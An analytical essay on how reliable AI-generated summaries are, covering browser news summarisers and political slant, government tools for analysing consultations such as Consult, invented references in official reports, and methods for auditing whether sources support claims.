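*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion. In February and March 2026, the researchers' software opened 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet and used each browser's built-in summariser. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% were unverifiable, meaning they contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out.

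Much of the apparent conflict comes from the difference in tasks. The browsers summarised one open article, whereas the assistants also had to find and cite their sources, which gave them more ways to fail. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mainly because 72% had a sourcing problem, such as a misleading or missing link. The other three assistants combined had a significant issue in about 34% of their answers. But excluding direct quotations, Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual errors, at 14%, while the others ranged from 16% to 20%.

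The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), says that AI assistants do this 45% of the time. That overgeneralises, because the figure also includes answers that have correct facts but no links.

The studies also count different things. The 45% is a share of answers, and the 82.8% is a share of sentences. A low error rate per sentence can still affect many summaries. If each sentence independently has a 2.5% chance of contradicting the article, the chance that a ten-sentence summary contains at least one contradiction is

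$$1-(1-0.025)^{10} \approx 0.22$$

If errors were independent, about 22% of ten-sentence summaries would contradict their source somewhere. Ten sentences is a realistic length, since the sample that Xia and colleagues checked by hand had 880 sentences in 90 summaries. The same calculation gives about 17% for Edge and 28% for Chrome. But errors may not be independent. If they cluster in difficult articles, fewer summaries contain one.

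The share of unsupported sentences, 17.2%, allows a rough check on this estimate. If these errors were independent, about 85% of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one. But only 12.1% of Chrome's summaries, 25.3% of Edge's and 42.1% of Comet's were fully accurate, so about 74% overall had at least one unsupported sentence. The lower figure suggests that errors cluster or that many summaries are shorter than ten sentences, and that the true figure for contradictions is probably also below 22%. Counting whole summaries also reverses the ranking of the browsers. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, but Comet was the most likely to produce a summary with no unsupported ones.

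The graders applied different standards, so the browsers' per-summary rate of 74% isn't directly comparable with the assistants' 45%. The journalists called an inaccuracy significant only if it could materially mislead the reader. When they included lesser issues, 81% of the assistants' answers had at least one. Xia and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to grade each sentence, and a single unconfirmed fact was enough to fail it. One sentence failed because it correctly described the Sensex and Nifty stock indices as Indian, which the article didn't mention.

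The unsupported rate also depends on whether sentences or individual claims are counted. If each sentence contains three claims with independent errors, 17.2% of sentences being unsupported corresponds to about 6% of claims. The browsers' 17.2% of unsupported sentences is therefore not directly comparable with the 11.0% of unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues found in Google's AI Overviews.

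GPT-5.5 agreed with human labels for 94% of the sentences in the hand-checked sample, so its overall count is probably about right. A person then sorted the errors in that sample. Only nine sentences (1%) contained a wholly made-up claim, but each was in a different summary, so 10% of the summaries were affected. The most common error was misattribution. For example, an article might report that one official said X and another said Y, and the summary would attribute both statements to both officials. Xia and colleagues regard most of the inaccuracies as relatively minor. That seems right for the stock indices, but who said what is often the whole point of a political story, so a journalist might well have called some of these errors significant.

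Checking sentences this way can't detect omissions, and neither can checking the links in the speed-limit briefing. The EBU and BBC journalists did look for omissions. Copilot wrote the shortest answers, and 23% of them had a significant problem with context, more than twice the rate of most of its rivals. When Italy's Rai asked it about the recovery of the sunken yacht *Bayesian*, it didn't mention that a diver's death during the preparations had delayed the work considerably.

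The broadcasters have a stake in the results because they are asking regulators to act against AI companies, and their own journalists graded the answers. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favouring particular products, though they could still have been strict with all of them. However, Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish press research organisation repeated the study and got similar results.

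The age of the data is a bigger problem. The answers came from products such as ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and the assistants were already improving. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue had fallen to 37%, from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025. The 45% figure shouldn't serve as an estimate of how current assistants perform, though the EBU was still citing it at a United Nations event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

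### Is a calmer summary a better one?

Xia and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate the political slant, anger and fear in each article and its summaries. Anger changed the most. The model detected it in 60% of the articles but in only 41% of Comet's summaries, 33% of Chrome's and 20% of Edge's. Summaries were less slanted than the original for 31% of the articles with an ideological slant.

Comet's summaries toned down about a fifth of the slanted articles but gave a slant to some neutral ones, so the share of neutral texts rose only from 60.8% to 62.7%. With Edge's summaries, it rose to 74.8%.

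Shortening can also make an article more alarming. About 12% of articles that expressed no fear got summaries that did, often because the summaries had dropped hedges and background. One article began by saying that a fire was under control and then explained how it had started. The summaries kept the same facts but put them in chronological order, so they opened with the fire breaking out and gave the reassurance later.

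It can be reasonable to tone news down, because partisan news can increase hostility between parties and negative news drives some people away from politics. A reader who asks for a summary may also just want to know what happened. But an article's tone can show how urgent its author thinks a matter is, and a summary of an opinion piece is poor if it leaves out the opinion. Someone who reads a toned-down summary of a furious column may wrongly think the columnist was calm.

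I think the best test is therefore whether the reader knows about the change.

Readers could choose or refuse a neutral summary if a browser's button were labelled "neutral summary". When the button is labelled only "summarise" and the summaries soften some articles more than others, an editorial decision has been made for readers without telling them. Edge introduced 3.5% of its summaries as "neutral", but usually described them only as "clear, concise".

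The amount of softening varied with the article's slant. The table shows how often a summary was more neutral than an article that leaned left, leaned right, favoured Republicans or criticised them.

| Browser | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Pro-Republican | Anti-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 34% | 53% | 53% | 24% |
| Chrome | 30% | 28% | 40% | 24% |
| Comet | 21% | 19% | 31% | 20% |

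For Democrats there was little difference on average, with summaries more neutral than the originals for 35% of favourable articles and 33% of critical ones. The original articles included 5.0 critical of Republicans for every favourable one. In Edge's summaries of the same articles, that ratio rose to 7.2, while the ratio for Democrats fell from 2.8 to 2.3. Comet's summaries left the Republican ratio at 5.0. Someone who read the news through Edge would have seen less criticism of both parties, but a less favourable balance for Republicans.

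This doesn't prove that anyone at Microsoft intended a partisan effect. When Xia and colleagues read a sample of the articles, they found that praise was often in the framing, which summaries easily lose, while criticism of Republicans tended to be the main subject. A rule that doesn't mention party could therefore affect the parties differently. That explains the gap between browsers less well, since all three summarised the same articles. Edge also used the word "neutral" in 6.6% of its introductions to summaries of pro-Republican articles, compared with 1.9% for pro-Democratic ones. The ratings are imperfect, as GPT-5.2 matched a human annotator's score for ideological slant only 80% of the time in a sample of 100 texts. But bias in the grader alone is unlikely to explain why Edge differed so much from Comet.

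An auditor would need Microsoft's instructions to the model to find out whether the difference was deliberate. Without them, the auditor could still show that the difference exists, as long as the standard is clear. Applying the same rule to every article and preserving the balance of coverage are both defensible standards, and a summariser can meet one while failing the other.

### What a changed tone does to readers

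*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) examined both texts and their effects on people, whereas Xia and colleagues measured only texts. Across the models tested, summaries and other outputs changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42% of cases. In 10.12% of cases, the models gave undue prominence to material from the beginning of the input, which is one way a qualification near the end of a document can get lost.

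UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which researchers asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets and radios. Those who read AI summaries of reviews said yes in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The university describes the first group as 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 62% more likely in relative terms.

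The experiment shows that a change of tone can affect a decision, but not how much an ordinary summary does. The researchers chose examples in which the framing had changed dramatically, for instance from negative to positive. If the 26% of summaries with changed sentiment all had the full 32-point effect and the rest had none, the average effect would be about eight points. Even that is probably too high, because most changes are less extreme and some go in the opposite direction. Most of the models were also small or old, and choosing a headset is very different from voting or making a medical decision.

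Alessa and colleagues tried 18 methods of reducing these problems. Some worked for particular models and tasks, but none worked for all of them, and some made the models less reliable in other ways.

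## How AI combines evidence and opinion for policymakers

Few officials could check a summary of 50,000 answers to a public consultation against the answers themselves, so they depend on the method that produced it. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year and has published detailed tests of Consult, the AI tool it built to analyse them.

### From answers to themes

When officials analyse a consultation by hand, they usually read a sample of the answers, list common themes, and then note which themes each answer mentions. Consult follows the same outline, as Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) explains. The software looks for recurring topics in all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes. The officials running the consultation add, edit or remove themes and approve the list. A language model then maps each answer to one or more themes. A dashboard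 shows how often each theme came up and lets officials open the original answers.

An objection that isn't on the signed-off list can't appear in the counts, however well the model reads the answers. The counts also don't measure how good an argument is, so officials still have to judge that themselves. But they can use the dashboard to trace each number back to the answers behind it.

A prose summary may leave out who held a view and how many people shared it. Canada's innovation ministry used several language models to sort more than 64,000 responses about its AI strategy. According to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, the published summary said that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, but did not say who these respondents were or how many there were. The ministry reported a success rate of at least 90% in categorising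 responses, but did not explain how it defined success.

Counts can also mislead if the answers didn't come from people. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* describes a 2023 UK consultation on vaping in which 90,835 of 118,756 responses were machine-generated. All but two of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Officials noticed the duplicated wording and the small cluster of internet addresses, and removed the machine-generated responses. Of the remaining responses, 79.6% supported restrictions. If the fakes had stayed in, even a tool that mapped every response perfectly would have shown about 19% support.

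### What the benefits evaluation measured

The Department for Work and Pensions tested Consult on a sample of responses to its 2025 consultation on disability benefits before deciding whether to use it on all of them. A total of 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The main measure was the F1 score, which compares two sets of themes.

Suppose Consult maps an answer to themes A and B, and a reviewer decides that the right themes are A, B and C. Precision, the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepts, is 2 out of 2. Recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found, is 2 out of 3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

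$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times 1\times \frac{2}{3}}{1+\frac{2}{3}}=0.8$$

The evaluators calculated this for each answer and averaged the scores. The score is the same whichever theme is missing, so the answer would score 0.8 whether C was a complaint that thousands of people made or an objection that only three people thought of.

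In the first phase, pairs of reviewers checked the same 17,000 answers. Their final mappings were identical for 65% of answers, with an F1 score of 0.710. In the second phase, one reviewer checked each of 70,738 answers. The reviewers left Consult's mapping unchanged for 73% of answers, and the F1 score between Consult and the reviewers was 0.816. Incubator for AI concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

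That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because reviewers saw each answer with Consult's themes already ticked and changed the ticks if they disagreed. Suppose each reviewer independently changes 27% of the mappings. Consult and a reviewer then match 73% of the time. But two reviewers both leave a mapping alone only $0.73^2$, or about 53%, of the time, and otherwise match only if they make the same change. Two people who start from the tool's answer can therefore easily disagree more with each other than with the tool. Reviewers could still have agreed more with each other than with Consult if it had made obvious mistakes that they all corrected identically, so the test has some value, but it can't replace one in which people work independently, without seeing Consult's ticks.

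The two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. Nobody measured how well two reviewers agreed in the second phase, and that missing measurement may matter. On responses from a separate campaign website, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the two sets of reviewers in the first phase, while the reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other. Consult scored 0.86 in the second phase, but two reviewers might also have agreed much better by then.

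Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so by their judgement Consult missed about three times as many themes as it wrongly assigned. The true number of missed themes may be higher, because reviewers have to compare an answer with the whole list to notice a missing theme, while a wrong one is already ticked on the screen. People checking a machine's work also tend to accept what it shows them. The median review took 19 seconds, but many answers were short, so this wasn't necessarily careless. The answers they reviewed in under five seconds averaged 14 words, and reviewers still made an average of 0.40 changes to each.

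The evaluators also tested whether the reviewers' changes affected the order of the themes, which matters more to policymakers than exact counts. The themes moved by half a place on average and never by more than three. The test left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers to a question. That was sensible, since a few answers can reorder rare themes. But if a question had 5,000 answers, the test would leave out a point that 240 people made. In a consultation on disability benefits, people with an uncommon condition could easily give fewer than 5% of the answers and still know about a serious problem with the policy.

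Reviewers indicated that 4.5% of answers in the second phase, or about 3,200, made a substantive point that no theme on the list covered. This suggests the list hadn't missed a very common theme, though it may have missed many rare ones. The evaluators checked whether Consult did worse with answers from disabled people and found almost no difference. Reviewers changed 27.0% of the mappings for people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% for those who didn't.

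Another comparison makes Consult look better than it should. In the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a press release about a review of the water industry, Consult "agreed with one or both" of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Consult had two chances to match and the groups had one. If agreement means choosing identical themes, Consult can have matched both groups at most 55% of the time, because the groups must then also have matched each other. Its average agreement with a single group was therefore at most

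$$\frac{83\%+55\%}{2}=69\%$$

That would still be higher than 55%, but the gap is at most half what the press release implies.

Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water review in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Staff also read the responses from stakeholders in detail. The UK's technology department, DSIT, said in *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that major consultations would soon use Consult without officials reviewing every response individually. Officials would still review the themes and could search the answers on the dashboard. But reviewers in the benefits evaluation changed 27% of the mappings, and most changes like these would not be made without individual review.

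### When people cannot see the tool's answers

The Department for Transport developed its own tool with the Alan Turing Institute and ran the kind of test that the Consult evaluation lacked. The tool makes several passes over the answers in random order, merges the themes it finds, and assigns a theme to an answer only if most of the models agree. It also looks for "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that could matter for policy. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compares the tool's results with the work of people who hadn't seen its output, and separately with that of people who started from its output and corrected it.

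| Test of the Transport tool | People worked independently | People corrected the tool's output |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 score for mapping answers to themes | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The department says anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point, is a risk in the second kind of test. But anchoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two tests used different questions and different people. Crowd-workers did much of the independent coding, while officials and researchers who knew the subject made the corrections. The independent test may also understate the tool's accuracy, since some themes that only the tool found could be genuine.

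It is fairer to compare the tool's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. The department measured both using Cohen's kappa and a related measure, which correct for chance agreement and equal 1 when agreement is perfect. Across ten questions, the score was 0.56 between the tool and people, and 0.52 between people. But crowd-workers coded eight of the ten. On the only question that the department's own researchers coded independently, they scored 0.77 with each other and the tool scored 0.60. That comparison covers just 50 answers, so it doesn't prove much, but it suggests that a tool can match crowd-workers without matching specialists.

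The department asks staff to check the list of themes against a random sample of answers. In its example, where 15 themes each appear in at least 5% of 5,000 answers, staff should read about 120 answers to be roughly 95% sure of seeing every theme. The same sample is much less reliable for rare views. It has about a 0.2% chance of missing a view that appears in 5% of all answers, but a 30% chance ($0.99^{120}$) of missing one that appears in 1%. The department's consultation on driving-test bookings had about 25,600 answers per question, so 1% would be about 256 people. The tool processes every answer, so it has an advantage here over an official who reads only a sample. But if the tool misses a rare point, the human check may well miss it too.

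The department also hoped to use the model's confidence to show which mappings were doubtful, but the model rated every mapping the developers tested as almost certain, including those that reviewers considered wrong. Users now see confidence intervals, which show how much a theme's share might vary with a different sample of answers, but not how often the model misclassified an answer.

The department advises staff in its guidance to write "a dominant view was" rather than "47% of respondents felt". People choose whether to answer a consultation, so even a perfect count wouldn't measure public opinion. A ranking of themes is of limited use to a minister for the same reason. A rare theme can also contain a legal or practical problem that nobody in the department had considered.

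### Whose views go missing

Consult outputs counts, but many systems write a prose summary instead. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well such summaries cover unusual opinions. Researchers collected 1,000 opinions on US tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from most people's. Eighteen models summarised the opinions. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, then scored how well each summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

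People who considered themselves in the minority got lower scores with every model. The gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst models in the wider benchmark were only about 0.07 apart. When the researchers divided opinions at random instead, the gap was just 0.001 to 0.002.

People can be wrong about whether their opinions are unusual. One participant who said they held a minority view wrote that more data was needed on tariffs, which many others also thought. The researchers therefore used software to find opinions that differed in content from the rest, such as one that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Most models also represented these opinions less well, with average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04, even though fewer than 10% of the people in the two groups overlapped. The scoring model's ratings had a correlation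 of only about 0.48 with people's, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact size of the gap.

Some gap is also defensible, because a short summary should probably give more space to a view that 600 people hold than to one that six hold. An official who wants to know how respondents divide needs proportions, while one who wants to know what could go wrong needs to see every distinct argument at least once. A summary can't easily do both, so whether it is fair depends on its purpose.

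Fairness between speakers is easier to define in a parliamentary debate. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and software compared the reconstruction with the original speech. If a summary left out a speaker or credited their speech to someone else, the reconstruction would not match the original.

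Most models represented speakers in the middle of a debate less well than those at the start or end, though GPT-5 showed little of this. Two small models ignored many of the middle speakers completely. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference. Speaking order had less effect when each speech was summarised separately, the issues, positions, arguments and proposals were grouped, and the final text was written from those. However, summarising in stages can lose qualifications, as with the research agents that pass condensed findings to each other.

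It also revealed that one small model's summaries included more of what left-of-centre parties had said. The model had previously left out so many speakers that this difference was undetectable, but it showed once the model covered the debate more evenly. The Claude models showed a similar pattern. The imbalance came mostly from leaving out more of what the other parties said, rather than from misreporting it.

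Speakers of languages other than English also did worse, especially those whose languages have less text online. This result is harder to interpret because it appeared even when the models worked from official English translations. The translations may have lost some meaning, or the comparison software may be less accurate in those languages.

Governments can also ask a model to predict what the public will say about a proposal. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, tested this with 558 US rulemakings, in which federal agencies must invite public comments on proposed rules. They had five models comment on the proposals and compared the results with the public's comments. Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a human claim. Some of the others may have been valid points that nobody raised, but the models also expressed a narrower range of opinion. They opposed a proposal outright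 in 5.1% of their claims, compared with 30.4% of human claims. GPT-5 mini suggested a modification in 85.9% of its claims, and 60.3% of its arguments were about procedure, compared with 15.7% of people's.

Most of the models agreed least with labour unions. When a claim by GPT-4o mini addressed the same point as a real comment, it agreed with government bodies 68% of the time and with unions 38% of the time. For GPT-5, the range was narrower, from 68% for industry to 61% for unions. About three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with only 6% of the models' claims. Asking models to write as particular kinds of stakeholder increased the share of human claims they covered, largely because they wrote more, but didn't remove the skew.

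These models wrote their own comments rather than summarising other people's, so the results don't show that Consult would leave out the unions' objections. But the results are a reason not to replace a consultation with simulated comments. An official who did so might expect requests for clearer procedures and then face a union that wants the rule withdrawn.

### References to works that do not exist

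Policymakers also rely on reports that combine published research. The easiest fault to prove in these reports is a reference to a work that doesn't exist. A language model can produce such a reference because it writes a plausible author, title and journal the same way it writes any other text.

In 2025 Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, read a report by the consultancy Deloitte on Australia's system for penalising welfare recipients. The report cited a book he had never heard of, supposedly by one of his colleagues, on a subject outside the colleague's field. The book didn't exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and refunded part of its fee. The government said the recommendations hadn't changed. Rudge's discovery showed that nobody had checked those references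 properly, but it didn't show whether the model had also helped reach any of the findings.

Later that year The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, found false citations in a Deloitte report on the Canadian province's health workforce. Its reporters looked up the cited papers and contacted researchers the report named as authors. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations. Readers couldn't tell from the false citations whether Deloitte's description of its AI use was true.

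The US news site NOTUS used similar methods on the Trump administration's May 2025 report on children's health. An epidemiologist listed as an author of a paper the report cited told NOTUS that she hadn't written it. The Washington Post then found that some of the report's web addresses contained markers that OpenAI's tools can leave behind. The markers were good evidence that someone had used AI to find or format references, but they couldn't show whether the report's writers had reached their conclusions first and then looked for support, which people can do without AI.

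Researchers at a German university tried to follow the links in reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and found faulty references. The agency said it had used AI for minor editing. Readers can't tell from a broken link whether the model changed only the footnote or also the assessment of a threat.

The South African news outlet News24 checked the references in the government's draft AI policy with the journals cited. At least six of the 67 references were to articles that didn't exist, and the minister withdrew the draft. It remained unclear whether a model had proposed any of the policies, or whether the other references supported the statements they accompanied. The World Bank has also withdrawn a report that contained invented references.

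In most of these cases, outsiders found the problem with ordinary methods, such as knowing a colleague's work, opening a link or asking an editor. Software can now do much of this checking before publication, which will spare governments some embarrassment. But a ministry that only deletes six false references will still publish the same policy, and outsiders will no longer have the clue that made them ask how the document was written.

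## Checking whether sources support each claim

After removing invented references, an auditor still has to compare each claim with its source to see whether the source supports it. A patient person can do this for one briefing, but researchers who study thousands of texts use software that follows much the same steps.

1. Split the text into claims. "Injuries fell by 18% and most residents approve" contains two.
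2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing pronouns and relative dates. "They fell last year" becomes "Road injuries in Eastmere fell in 2025".
3. Confirm that the cited page or paper exists.
4. Fetch it and save a copy, since the page may change.
5. Find the passage that bears on the claim.
6. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is silent on it.
7. Total the verdicts, and count separately the claims that have no citation and the sources that nobody could open.

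A mistake in an early step affects the later ones. In the audit of Google's AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues, a language model split the overviews into about 13 claims each. Two people checked its work on 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, or about one in six. The later steps never tested the facts it missed.

### Citation precision and recall

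Two measures summarise the verdicts. Citation recall is the share of claims supported by their citations, and citation precision is the share of citations that help support the claim they accompany.

$$\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{claims that their citations support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{citation precision}=\frac{\text{citations that help support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

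Suppose the town council's next briefing, on cycle lanes, makes ten claims and has twelve links.

| Claims | Links | What the auditor finds | Supported claims | Useful links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 4 | Each claim has one link, to a page that supports it | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | Two pages support the claim; the third is the council's home page | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | The claim is that cycling rose by a fifth; one page has the old figure and the other has the new one | 1 | 2 |
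| 7 | 1 | The page contradicts the claim | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | Both pages are on the right topic but don't address the claim | 0 | 0 |
| 9–10 | 0 | No links | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | | 6 | 8 |

Recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 8/12, or 67%. An auditor needs both, because a system can raise one while lowering the other. Attaching all twelve links to every claim might raise recall, but most of those links would be useless. A briefing whose only link goes to a page that supports claim 1 would have 100% precision but only 10% recall.

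Published audits often use different counting rules. If the auditor ignores the two claims without links, 75% of the rest pass. If the auditor judges each link separately, claim 6 fails, because neither page supports it alone. An auditor who accepts support from any page on the briefing's list might pass claim 9 as well. The same briefing can therefore get quite different scores even if no auditor makes a mistake.

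### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues used the last of these rules. For each of the 7,583 overviews they collected, they gave the judging model the text of every cited page it could use. The model sorted 98,020 claims into five groups.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A cited page reports this directly. |
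| Loosely supported | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. A cited page gives that time for the 2025 ceremony. |
| Sources disagree | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024. One cited page has 2024 and another has 2023. |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. A cited page explains that it loops around without entering orbit. |
| Not addressed | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. No cited page mentions AXS. |

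The last three groups make up the 11.0% of claims that were unsupported. At least one cited page conflicted with 4.1% of claims, and no cited page addressed another 7.0%. About 42% of the overviews had no unsupported claims, while in 2.7% fewer than half the claims had support.

The 11.0% figure depends on debatable decisions. A strict auditor would probably reject the claim about when the Oscars end, and rejecting every loosely supported claim would raise the figure to 15.4%. But the researchers' software didn't read pages on social media and video sites, and many of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited such pages. If those pages supported all of these claims, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also caused false alarms because the software often fetched the weather page hours or days after Google had shown the forecast, by which time the numbers had changed.

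Claims were most often supported on health (94.8%) and politics (93.7%), two subjects where errors can do a lot of harm. Support was almost uncorrelated with the credibility of the cited sites (about 0.045), so switching to more reputable sites probably wouldn't by itself reduce unsupported claims much.

In a second audit, for The New York Times, Oumi, a start-up that develops a claim-checking model, checked whether the answers were correct and whether the linked pages supported them. It searched Google for the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, a set compiled by OpenAI, once in late 2025 and again in early 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%. But among the correct answers, the share that the linked pages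 didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to about 40%.

Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA result on a version that Google has corrected. That is a reasonable answer to the first objection, and errors in the answer key wouldn't affect the finding about links much anyway, since a judge can compare a claim with a page without knowing the right answer. Oumi's reply doesn't answer the second objection. SimpleQA's compilers chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so ordinary searches are probably easier.

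Oumi found support for only 67% of individual claims, compared with 89% in the audit by Xu and colleagues. The two audits used different questions and different evidence. Many of Google's links lead to a particular passage, and Oumi showed its judge only those passages. If the supporting sentence was two paragraphs further down, the claim failed Oumi's test but could pass the other one. Oumi's test is closer to the experience of a reader who clicks a link and reads only the highlighted text.

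### Right answers with the wrong links

A model can answer correctly from its training data even when the linked pages don't support the answer. If a newer model answers more questions correctly this way but the software that chooses links is no better, accuracy rises while the share of answers with good links may not. Oumi also counted an answer as correct if it got the question right, but as fully supported only if the links backed every claim in it. Longer overviews contain more claims that could lack support, so an increase in length alone could produce a change like the one Oumi found.

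A claim can match a cited page and still be wrong if the page is wrong. Google said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that gave conflicting dates. In other cases, Google misreported a good page. One overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction.

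A reader who only wants a date may not mind a useless link if the date is right, but a council officer who has to defend a figure in a meeting needs the link almost as much as the figure.

### Checking that a reference exists

Software can check whether a web page exists by requesting its address. If nothing loads, it can look for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used this method to check links from ten AI products, mostly from 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the links led nowhere and had no archived copy, so the products had probably invented them, though some may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

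Dead links are fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers gave three newer models a tool to test their own links and replace the bad ones, fewer than 1% of the final links were confirmed dead. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20%, often because a website blocked it. A smaller model with the same tool kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected.

Academic references are harder to check because people write them in many ways. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that extracts the title, authors, journal and year from a reference, searches the web and scholarly databases for a matching record, and compares the details. They tested it on 2,889 real references and 467 that were invented or had serious errors, all from actual manuscripts. The system caught 95% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones. GPTZero, a commercial checker,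 caught 72% and wrongly flagged 47%.

When most references are real, even a 5% false alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. In a set of 1,000 references with ten fakes, CiteAudit would catch nine or ten of the fakes and also flag about 50 real references. The flags are useful as a list of references for someone to look up, but they are poor grounds for accusing an author.

The CiteAudit results also show how an artificial test can mislead. In a second test, Shi and colleagues made the fake references by altering real ones. GPT-5.2 didn't wrongly flag any of the 3,586 real references in that test, but it wrongly flagged 48% of the real references in the test that used actual manuscripts. GPTZero caught the same proportion of fakes in both tests, which the researchers use to argue that the artificial test is realistic, but its false alarm rate was 17% in the artificial test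 and 47% in the manuscript test.

These tools check whether a work exists, but not whether it is relevant. *BizSage* (2026) describes an audit in which about 40% of the valid references from one research agent, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields, though all of them would have passed an existence check.

### Citing individual sentences from the start

Checking is easier if each citation leads to a sentence rather than a whole page. *sui-1* (Droste, Harries and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to cite this way. Before the model receives a document, software gives every sentence an eight-character code. The model puts the relevant code after each claim, and the reader can use it to open the original sentence. Software can detect an invented code immediately because it won't match anything in the document.

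A real code can still point to a sentence that doesn't support the claim. In the tests, 90.5% of sui-1's summaries passed a check for unsupported facts, the same percentage as for the general-purpose model it was built from. The training greatly improved the summaries' format and coverage of the main points, but there is no sign that it made them more accurate. A council officer could check one of these summaries much faster, but would probably find about as many errors. The method also assumes someone has already chosen the document, so it can't prevent a bad choice.

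### Long reports by research agents

Research agents produce far more citations than anyone is likely to check. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them search the web and write cited reports. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. A reader who only checks that a few links look relevant could therefore be far too confident in the report.

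The models' citations were worse when they searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine information from many pages.

That is plausible, but the scoring may explain part of the decline. If a paragraph has one link at the end, the software applies it to all the preceding sentences without links, even if the writer meant it to cover only the last one. The software also judges each link alone, so a claim that combines two pages, like claim 6 in the cycle-lane briefing, can fail against both. Longer searches may well lead to reports with more sentences of both kinds. The steep fall for GPT-5.4 is a good reason to check long reports carefully, but I wouldn't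 conclude from it that 83% of the claims in such a report are wrong.

When a team of agents writes a report, an auditor may also want to know where an error entered. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a method in which people compare a sentence in the report with the planning agent's plan, the researching agents' notes and the list of pages the agents verified. If the sentence goes beyond all of these, the writing agent probably introduced the error. If it matches a note, they then check the note against the web page.

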